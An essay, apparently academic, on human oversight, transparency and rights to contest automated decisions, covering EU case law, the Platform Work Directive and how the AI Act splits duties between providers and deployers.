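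Several of the documents in Green's survey recommend combining oversight with transparency, on the view that people must understand how an algorithm works to oversee it meaningfully. Green replies that in experiments, explanations have not helped people make better use of predictions and have sometimes led them to trust wrong ones. If he is right, combining the two protections adds to the harm, because the agency can point to both a reviewer and an explanation, and the system looks safer even though no more of its errors are discovered.

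That step depends on the experiments, but another part of his argument does not. Even if overseers could catch every inaccurate result, that would not fix a tool whose purpose is unjust, such as one that extends surveillance to people who should not be under it. Their success would even make the tool harder to oppose, because its owners could say it had reliable quality control.

Green therefore wants the main safeguard to come before an agency uses the system. In the first of his proposal's two stages, the agency must justify in writing using an algorithm for the decision. Some uses would be forbidden outright, and Green cites the many scholars and communities who would ban facial recognition and predictive policing. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm may largely settle decisions that need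 little discretion, while people alone should make decisions that need a lot of it if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may bring in the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. An agency that relies on human overseers must also show that they can do the job, first in experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners, and must keep tracking how staff override the system.

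In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report to the City Council on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council debates the report at a public meeting before it votes. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which they publish a proposed rule, take comments and justify the final version in light of those comments.

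This proposal supports only a partial separation of oversight and transparency. Green counts an algorithm as trustworthy only if its source code, training data and development process are transparent, and his second stage would achieve little if the public could not read the agency's reasons. He does not make oversight depend on explaining each case to a reviewer, but the institutional oversight he proposes requires more disclosure than many deployers now provide. That information goes to people other than the case reviewer, while they can still refuse the system.

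Green's criticism can also be applied to his own remedy, since a city council's vote is a more impressive endorsement than a clerk's signature and might shield a bad system from later complaints. Green can answer that his process puts the burden of proof on the agency and lets the council refuse, whereas the clerk had no say in whether to buy the system. But a council can still approve a system on weak evidence. Its approval also does nothing for a person whom a good system has judged wrongly, which is presumably one reason Green does not propose removing human reviewers altogether.

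### When the model does the analysis itself

All three arguments assume that an overseer can look at a machine's results without examining how it works. How far this is possible depends on the kind of result. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) distinguish narrow tools, built for one defined task, from general-purpose models, which respond to almost any instruction in ordinary language.

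A narrow tool might estimate the risk that a suspect will reoffend. Its developers defined the task in advance and measured how often it is wrong. An officer who receives the score does not have to check the calculation. She considers information the tool could not take into account, perhaps that the suspect has been in hospital for a month, and decides whether the score still makes sense. Because the tool and the officer do different jobs, Relins and Birks think her oversight can work without access to how the tool produced the score.

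A general-purpose model can take over the officer's own job. Suppose she asks it to read 200 pages of reports about a family and assess whether a child may be in danger, and it returns two fluent pages. Unless she already knows what the reports contain, she has to read them to find out whether the model left out something important, and that is the work it was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot have both the promised saving of time and meaningful review of this kind of output. They also argue that an explanation from the model would not solve the problem, because it comes from the same process as the analysis and may not reflect what produced the result.

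They are right about omissions, but they overstate the difficulty of catching other errors. Checking work is often quicker than doing it. If each sentence of the summary refers to a page of the reports, the officer can look up the five most important claims in a few minutes and catch an invented one. She cannot use this method to notice that the summary has left out a reported bruise. To look for such omissions, the organisation could have experienced staff analyse a sample of the files independently and compare the results, which is close to what London recommends. Relins and Birks doubt that this would show much, because two competent officers may disagree about what a good analysis contains, and because each new version of a model may fail differently. These obstacles are serious for a two-page assessment, but smaller when a welfare office uses the same model only to copy dates and amounts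 from a claimant's letters, since errors there are easy to define and count. Relins and Birks would nevertheless treat any system with a general-purpose model at one of its steps as general-purpose.

Their account of narrow tools is too optimistic in one respect, because an officer who can judge a risk score in context may still judge it badly. Green cites evidence that American judges who depart from such scores often do so to the defendant's disadvantage. But narrow tools and general-purpose analyses do differ in what an overseer needs to know. For a narrow tool, its error rates and her own knowledge of the case may be enough. For a general-purpose analysis, she needs the underlying material and time to read it, so the less she knows about how the model reached its account, the more of the work she has to repeat.

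Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use narrow tools where they can and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence of how these models perform in particular policing tasks. An independent regulator would produce that evidence and decide when it is sufficient. Like Green, they respond to weak oversight of single cases by proposing stronger oversight of the whole system. Their proposal also requires openness, as Green's does, because the regulator would have to publish its methods and findings in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

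The same problem is more acute with software agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains nothing from having the agent, and if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a breach of confidence too late. The paper therefore proposes adding anticipatory oversight, with rules set in advance that also tell the agent when to refer a matter back to her. She can write the rules without knowing how the model works, but to revise them sensibly she needs logs of the agent's actions and the justifications it gave for them, and those justifications help her only to the extent that they are true.

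## The case that a right to contest must join the two

Supporters of the third position argue that oversight and transparency protect an affected person only when they are combined in one procedure, in which she receives reasons, answers them, and gets a decision on her answer from someone with authority. They accept that a legislature may write the two duties separately, assign them to different organisations and enforce them apart. Their argument starts from cases such as that of an applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment. She knows she paid on time, but neither the model nor the bank's reviewer has that information.

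Under a right to contest, the reviewer needs to understand less than he would if overseers had to understand the machine. The applicant supplies the reason to doubt the decision, so the reviewer has to judge her proof of payment but doesn't need to understand the neural network. The bank must do more than it would if oversight and transparency were kept separate, because it has to make sure her letter reaches the reviewer. Otherwise, his full authority and the full reasons she was given achieve nothing.

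### What a challenge needs

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, make the legal case for a right to contest automated decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that a person facing a serious decision is entitled to notice and a fair hearing. American proposals for regulating AI had mostly relied on measures that apply to whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban would keep these and add a right that individuals could use against companies as well as public bodies. They recognise that this right depends on other protections, since people who get poor notice or little information cannot mount a serious challenge.

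Rights to contest differ in how much the law specifies. A legislature can set out the procedure in advance, including the form of notice and the deadlines for complaint and reply, or it can declare that people may contest and leave the details to others, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. These rights also range from procedural to substantive. A purely procedural right would get a loan applicant a hearing, while a substantive one would also determine when she wins, for example whenever a refusal rested on a false entry. Without some such standard, a bank could hear every complaint and reject them all.

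Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, finds two weaknesses in the right to human intervention. First, it is unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Second, even where the right clearly applies, people may lack the information they need to use it, or the person who intervenes may introduce their own biases. Almada therefore wants a means of contesting decisions to be a requirement at each stage of a system's life. The bare minimum, as quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), is a design that lets users and third parties effectively seek human intervention. In a bank, that would presumably include storing the values the model used for each applicant, because a reviewer cannot otherwise reconstruct a contested decision months later.

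Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, apply the idea to professionals who use algorithms in their work. In the book chapter version (2020), they regard explanation as a limited answer to opaque systems, especially in medicine, law and financial advice. They want tools that people can question while they work, and governance that supports critical scrutiny over time. Suppose a tool rates a client as willing to take large investment risks, but her adviser knows that she needs the money for a house next year. A contestable tool would let him dispute the rating on the spot, and his firm would study such disputes to see whether the tool misjudges other clients. The adviser has both the knowledge and the authority to challenge the rating, so one person combines the two protections. But the client depends on him to notice the mistake, and if he misses it, she still needs her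 own right to contest the rating.

A loan applicant may need more than reasons and a reviewer to contest a decision. Dignum, Michael and colleagues argue in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that contesting takes more than receiving an explanation, and *Beyond Explanation* identifies five ways the process can fail. A person may get no reasons. She may get reasons but no evidence with which to test them, or have evidence but nowhere to take it. She may find a forum that has no criteria for deciding her case. Or she may win and see no correction, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. To address the lack of evidence, the paper proposes letting people submit altered inputs and see whether the result changes, without access to the model's internals. The loan applicant could remove a missed payment from her inputs and see whether her score rises.

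The paper also examines 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, claimants with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and claimants without it in one of 11. The paper does not claim that access caused the success, because strong cases are more likely to reach court. A single researcher coded the cases and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which comes close to counting people who already had a good case. Six cases against online platforms are more informative, though few. The claimants had full access to evidence about the algorithms but lost every time, because an American statute shields platforms from liability and left the court no power to act on the evidence.

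People can, however, be protected without contesting a decision. A regulator who stops a failing system protects thousands who never complained, and a reviewer who happens to call the loan applicant may correct her file before she asks for anything. But both depend on someone else deciding to look, whereas a right to contest lets her seek a correction herself.

### A phone contract at 10 euros a month

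EU law already ties explaining a decision to contesting it, most clearly in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. By then it had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had been weighted equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this did not allow her to understand how the score was produced. The ruling became final, but the company supplied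 nothing further. CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce it, and the council refused because it considered that the company had already done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide what information the company must give her. It appointed an expert, who listed the personal data behind the score, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had sent her indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

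In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union answered the questions the Vienna court had referred in 2022. It held that the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their views on the decision and contest it (paragraph 55). People who do not understand the reasons cannot make full use of those rights (56). The GDPR therefore gives them a genuine right to an explanation (57), which must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (58), so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the one the company had described to CK, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual assessment (65).

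Because the explanation must help the person challenge the decision, the Court held that a company cannot comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the process, since neither is concise and intelligible (59). The company need not disclose the full algorithm (60), but it must enable the person to understand which of her data it used, however complex the operations were (61). For a profile like CK's, the national court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result (62). Her right to check that the data are correct comes from another part of the same article (63).

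A statement of that kind would show the loan applicant which entry to dispute. It is less useful to someone who suspects that the model weighs factors unfairly, because the company chooses which change to mention. The company could truthfully tell a customer that a higher income would have changed the decision and leave out that a different address would have changed it too.

The Court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see (74 and 76). Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a member state may not fix the outcome of this balancing in advance (75). An official who can see the protected material is also well placed to notice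 if the company's explanation does not match its calculation, which CK could hardly have done alone.

The judgment still leaves the right to reasons partly separate from the authority to change a decision. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the answer from the Court in Luxembourg, and none of these proceedings was about whether CK should have had the phone contract. The operator had turned her down, but the scoring company owed her the explanation, because the Court had held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision. Even if CK persuaded the scoring company that its assessment was wrong, she would still need the operator to reconsider her application.

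### One procedure for couriers and drivers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) brings the duties to explain and review a decision closer together by giving both to the company that makes it. The directive covers the estimated 43 million people in the EU who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. *EU Platform Work Directive* (Alvarado Caycho, 2026) lists both transparency and human oversight among the directive's aims for algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work and make decisions about workers.

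Suppose a delivery app's records show that a courier is often late because a bridge on her route is closed. Under the EU directive on gig work, as summarized in Punto Informatico's *Gig economy*, the platform must have told her that it uses automated systems to monitor her and make decisions about her. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close her account. If a decision infringes her rights, she can obtain an explanation and ask for human review. Member states must also provide impartial dispute resolution, compensation for violations, and protection against retaliation. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports a Commission statement that also groups together information, human review and the ability to contest.

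In this sequence, each right makes the next one usable. The courier learns from the notice that there is something to ask about, learns from the explanation that lateness counted against her, and can tell the reviewer about the bridge. The rule that a person must take the decision is weaker by itself. A supervisor who confirms forty suspensions an hour satisfies it, though his involvement is nominal. The courier's protection then depends mostly on the explanation and the review.

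Other parts of the directive apply whether or not anyone complains. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict who will join a union. They must also inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change these systems, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

Few couriers can use these rights yet. A directive obliges member states to change their own law, and until a state does so, workers generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported the day after the deadline of 2 December 2026 that only four member states had met it. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays her report, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania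 and Slovakia. In late November Human Rights Watch had counted three, without Lithuania, and had found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late states to court, and delays over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers cost Germany a €34 million fine in 2025. There is still almost no experience to show whether reviews under the directive change decisions.

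### Dependence on officials and experts

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that explaining individual decisions gives people the power its defenders promise. She writes about governments and first criticizes counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to change for the result to change. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, which might be as simple as arriving on time for appointments or as drastic as moving home. The advice gives parents a way to pursue the goal they care about most, but they cannot judge whether the advice makes sense and hardly dare ignore it. The state gains power over their private lives. If the parents comply, they also fit the system's patterns better, which makes the system more accurate and harder to reform.

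In Pamuk's view, fuller disclosure of how a model works creates a different dependence, on experts, because most citizens need them to select and translate technical information. These experts often come from the companies that build the systems. Her example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores the risk that a child is being mistreated. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk argues that officials have not publicly justified its trade-offs to the families it affects.

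She wants officials to justify the system as a whole, including why it exists, what its designers told it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it. England's exam grades in 2020 show why. Good students at large state schools suffered the biggest downward adjustments, and telling one student how to improve her predicted grade would have concealed this. When the government explained the choices behind the algorithm, the public could connect them to the pattern of results. Protests followed, and the head of Ofqual resigned.

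Much of the first criticism concerns advice about the future, whereas a right to contest lets a person challenge a decision already made. A parent who learns that missed appointments raised her score can do more than promise to be punctual; she can explain that she was in hospital and ask an official to reconsider. Pamuk herself says that automation is worse than ordinary bureaucracy partly because it removes the chance to plead one's case in person, and a hearing would restore that chance. Her criticism is stronger against paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because a company allowed to explain its decision through a counterfactual can steer the person towards adapting to it.

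How far people depend on experts varies with the dispute. The loan applicant needs only her receipt. CK needed an expert, but a court appointed one who did not work for the company. Supervisory authorities and courts are still intermediaries, and CK has to trust them with material she may never see. But they have legal duties towards her that a software supplier's consultants do not.

The exam case is harder to answer. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law, so a student who contested her grade might have had no legal ground on which to win, and a successful appeal would have left her classmates' grades unchanged. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. But an agency can also settle one complaint quietly and keep using the system as before.

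Some patterns are visible only to someone who can compare many results. *Beyond Explanation* describes how the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined iTutorGroup's results across applicants, found that the company's hiring software filtered out older people, and obtained a $365,000 settlement. A single rejected applicant would have had little chance of seeing this. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore proposes rights for groups to contest AI systems. Pamuk wants political accountability to supplement court challenges, which people will still need to correct errors in individual cases.

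### Who can afford to contest

A right that depends on a complaint helps the people who complain. If a bank wrongly refuses 50 applicants and ten of them object successfully, the other 40 are no better off. If those ten have the most time, education and confidence, the bank's remaining errors fall more heavily on people with less of these. A bank that expects few complaints also has little reason to prevent the errors.

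Some evidence suggests that people with a grievance stay silent. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users of online platforms had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no answer. CK had a lawyer and pursued the case for years over a contract worth €120 a year, which few people would do. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier in that position has little time to dispute a suspension, although losing the account could cost her all her income.

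One answer is to help people make their case. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* reports what 21 people who had rented out their homes said about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets. They wanted help understanding and contesting decisions, and a proper allocation of responsibility. The group is small, and people with homes to let are probably not those who find it hardest to complain, but if they want help, poorer people are likely to need more. Unions and advice centres could provide it. *Beyond Explanation* suggests that licensed representatives could test high-risk systems on people's behalf.

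A legislature can also move the burden to the deployer. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make suspension decisions whether or not the courier objects. It also presumes that a worker is an employee where the platform controls and directs the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A law on automated decisions could similarly require a bank that receives a complaint to prove that its data were correct. That would cost money, and Kaminski and Urban acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far meaningful challenges would reduce the savings from automation.

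Neither answer helps applicants who never find out that anything went wrong. They depend on what the deployer does with other people's complaints. If the ten applicants whose complaints succeeded all used a payment service that reports transfers a month late, the bank can search its files for the same fault and reopen the other refusals it affected without waiting for anyone to complain. The law would probably have to require this, since the bank gains little from searching.

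## How laws and principles give the two duties to different parties

When a bank buys its credit model from a software company, the company knows how the model behaves, the bank controls the loan, and the applicant knows whether her file is correct. A rule on oversight or transparency therefore has to specify which of them has a duty, and to whom. International bodies have mostly listed oversight and transparency separately. The EU's AI Act goes further and splits the duties between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it.

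### Separate items on a list

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, sets out seven requirements, the first of which is human agency and oversight and the fourth transparency. Under the guidelines, developers should build the requirements into their systems, deployers should make sure that the systems they use meet them, and the public should be able to insist on both.

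The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in the same year. Transparency and explainability together have their own principle. In the 2024 revision, human oversight appears as one safeguard under the principle on human rights and democratic values. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has separate headings for transparency and human oversight.

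The text under these headings separates the two duties less clearly. The OECD's transparency principle calls for information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them. UNESCO's adds that people should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision, which is a form of human review. The lists give the two protections separate names, but that is only weak evidence that they work separately. The lists are also not binding, so they could leave open who would employ the member of staff.

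The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, put both duties in one sentence of its 2024 convention on AI. Article 8 obliges each state that joins to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements, suited to the context and the risks. But a state may meet this obligation with two unrelated statutes enforced by different agencies. Article 14, on remedies, connects the two more firmly. For systems that can significantly affect human rights, it requires that affected people get enough information to contest the decision. The EU signed the convention in 2024 and plans to implement it mainly through the AI Act, which gives the two duties to different parties.

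Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, kept the two protections distinct but required both from the same body. Its 2019 judgments concerned teachers whom the education ministry's software had assigned to posts far from home. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the court set three separate conditions for using an algorithm in public decisions. First, people must be able to know that an automated process is deciding about them and understand its logic, including its priorities and data. Second, someone involved in the process must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated result. The third condition prohibits discrimination.

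The Italian judgment requires a ministry both to disclose its algorithm and to have people who can correct the results. The ministry cannot blame its supplier for secrecy, because the court held that companies whose software is used to exercise public power accept the transparency that comes with it. Disclosure is easier to demand of a ministry, which can write it into its contracts, than of a small employer that buys a recruitment tool from a multinational.

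### The AI Act's division

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, such as assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants or determining access to public benefits. Five of the Act's provisions govern most of the dealings between a software company, a bank and a loan applicant.

| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What it requires |
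|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, and a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output |
| Article 14 | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | A system that people can effectively oversee while it is in use |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Nobody named; authorities enforce it | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
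| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that a high-risk system is used in decisions about her |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The provider owes none of these duties to the affected person. The software company knows the most about the model, but everything she learns has to come through the bank.

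The instructions under Article 13 must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. They must also describe the oversight measures that Article 14 requires, so the two duties are closely connected for the provider.

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The first three abilities depend largely on knowledge and the last two on power. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal was less detailed than the final regulation on the human side of oversight. The legislature thus accepted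 much of the argument that overseers need to understand the machine, although understanding its limitations is less demanding than knowing how it produced each result.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 follows the same pattern, covering logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the corresponding design requirements. But the standard concerns what the provider builds and documents, not whether a bank using the system appoints a good reviewer or writes an applicant a useful letter. It therefore joins the two duties only until the provider hands over the system.

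Much of what the provider must do is also paperwork. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Most required an organisational process or a document, and only a minority directly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. The required documents can contain useful warnings, but a provider can produce them without checking whether any overseer has read them.

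### Whether deployers must carry out the provider's measures

Article 26 as a whole does not support the claim, sometimes made by critics of this division, that providers must specify oversight but deployers need not carry it out. These critics rely on Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities.

Article 26(1), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. Article 13 puts the oversight measures in those instructions, so a deployer that ignores the measures is not following the instructions. Article 26(2) adds a duty to assign oversight to suitable people. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to arrange their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", so a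 bank may choose which department carries out the measures but must still carry them out. A breach of Article 26 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

As critics point out, the provider's instructions may require very little. An instruction to have a credit officer check every refusal within 0.03 of the threshold gives the bank a real duty, but an instruction to "ensure appropriate human oversight" adds almost nothing to Article 26(2). A provider may prefer the vaguer instruction, because a product that needs many reviewers is harder to sell. Article 14(3) even lets the provider rely only on measures built into the system, if these are sufficient for the risks. The bank would then still have to appoint an overseer, but the instructions would give her no particular task.

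The Act also rarely requires anyone to confirm an individual result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Under Article 14(5), two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though some uses in policing and migration are exempt. The Act does not require a bank's overseer to confirm each refusal in this way.

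Some deployers do not know that they have any of these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many deployers read the Act's provider obligations and conclude that compliance is the vendor's job. This is based on one adviser's experience, not a survey, but the mistake is easy to make when a law divides duties between parties.

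### How far one warning travels

How well the division works depends on what information each party passes to the next. Suppose the software company's tests show that its model is unreliable for people with less than a year of payment records. Knowing this would help a recent immigrant whom the bank has refused because of her score, but the warning can stop at several points before it reaches her.

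The software company may never discover the weakness, or may never disclose it. Article 13 requires information about performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and a company that has not tested its software on people with short records has nothing to report. If it does report the weakness, it may say only that accuracy is lower for some customers.

The warning in the instructions still has to reach the person who reviews refusals. The bank must choose a competent and trained overseer, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to show her the instructions, so they may stay in the compliance department. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, also weakened the Act's general rule on staff knowledge. It replaced a duty to ensure that staff have sufficient AI literacy with a duty to take measures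 that support its development. The reasons given were that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

If the reviewer has read the warning and notices that the applicant has only eight months of records, she can set the score aside and assess the application herself. This protects the applicant even if she never hears of the problem. If the reviewer doesn't look at the file, the applicant has to find the problem herself.

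She should at least learn that software was involved. Under the duties listed in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the bank must tell people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. She can then ask for an explanation under Article 86. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies this right to decisions that a deployer bases on a listed system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

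The bank must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could truthfully tell the applicant that her score carried most weight and that her short payment record lowered it. But the wording does not clearly oblige the bank to tell her that the software company considers scores like hers unreliable, which is the fact she most needs if she wants to dispute the refusal.

Consumer groups want a more generous reading of Article 86. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Recital 171 of the Act supports this, because it describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. A recital can guide how a court reads Article 86, but it cannot by itself create a duty to disclose error rates.

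A bank that is willing to explain a decision may lack the information to do so. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that organisations and their reviewers may be unable to obtain or understand information about how their systems reach decisions. A bank with an opaque model might know the score and the refusal but not which entries mattered. Levitina also recommends that organisations tell people how much of a decision a human made and how the human and the system interacted. The applicant could then at least ask whether the reviewer knew about the model's weakness.

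Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, try to improve the explanation that the affected person receives. In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 will do no harm. With a complex model, both assumptions may be false. An explanation card would state when the advice holds. A sample card for a model trained on German credit data warns that a new job or another dependant could change the result.

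The cards shift the work of assessing an explanation from the applicant to whoever supplies it, which under Article 86 is the bank. But working out the conditions requires a mathematical analysis of the model's decision rule, and a bank that bought its model may lack the access or staff to do this. It would need the software company to build the cards into the product, which Article 13 does not clearly require.

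Suppose the warning does reach the applicant. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation but no right to have anyone reconsider the refusal. The Act's other individual remedy, Article 85, lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision but need not decide whether this applicant should have received her loan. Any right she has to human review comes from other law, such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

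The amended Act improves one route around these obstacles. Article 77 allows national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality authority that suspected discrimination against immigrants could therefore obtain the software company's documentation even if the bank had never read it. This helps institutional oversight more than it helps the applicant, who would still depend on the equality authority to take an interest.

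The chain is longer if the software company has built its product on another company's general-purpose model, for example to read bank statements. The model's developer must give the software company documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations, so the warning may have to start with that developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents widen the information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers, and concludes that disclosure duties do not adequately solve the problem of fragmented responsibility. A simpler version of the problem can arise when a loan is refused, because each company may have disclosed what it had to and the applicant may still not know what went wrong.

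### An explanation before the oversight

The two protections also take effect at different times. The amending regulation postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation's recitals explain why these duties were delayed but do not mention transferring them to other parties. *Article 14*, a reference page that its publisher checked against the official consolidated text, records no change to the oversight article since its adoption.

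The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so its date remained 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). This partly reflects the history of the Act. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission's original proposal regulated companies and gave individuals no rights of their own. The right to an explanation came later in the negotiations.

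As a result, for sixteen months an applicant may be able to demand an explanation from a bank that does not yet have to appoint an overseer and is not yet entitled to instructions from its supplier.

A bank could reply that the right does not yet apply to it. As amended, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Deployers count as operators, and every credit model now in use was on the market before December 2027, so read literally, the provision exempts the bank from Article 86 as well. An applicant could answer that the legislature listed the sections it wanted to postpone and did not include Article 86. Courts will have to settle the point. The exemption could last well beyond 2027, because the recitals extend it to later copies of the same type and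 model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Information without review in Australia and the United States

Other legislatures have imposed a duty to inform without a matching duty to review. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), a practitioners' guide, the duty applies when an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

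The policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone, and which they substantially inform. The rule covers much more than AI and can apply to a spreadsheet with formulas. The duty generally falls on the organisation that uses the program, not on its vendor. The guide therefore advises organisations to secure a contractual right to the information they need. Article 13 of the AI Act gives deployers roughly the same right by law.

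A refused applicant in Australia could read in her bank's privacy policy that software uses repayment histories to inform credit decisions. She would not learn from it that the software had scored her own application or that a missed payment had counted against her. The Australian privacy regulator suggests in its guidance that policies should help people request more information and challenge decisions, but the guidance is not strictly binding. A government review of the Privacy Act had also proposed a right to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but the 2024 amendment that introduced the new disclosures did not include it.

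American credit law gives the applicant much more, and did so long before machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and a statement that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

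A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the refusal relies on a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it. The lender must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give her the reasons for it.

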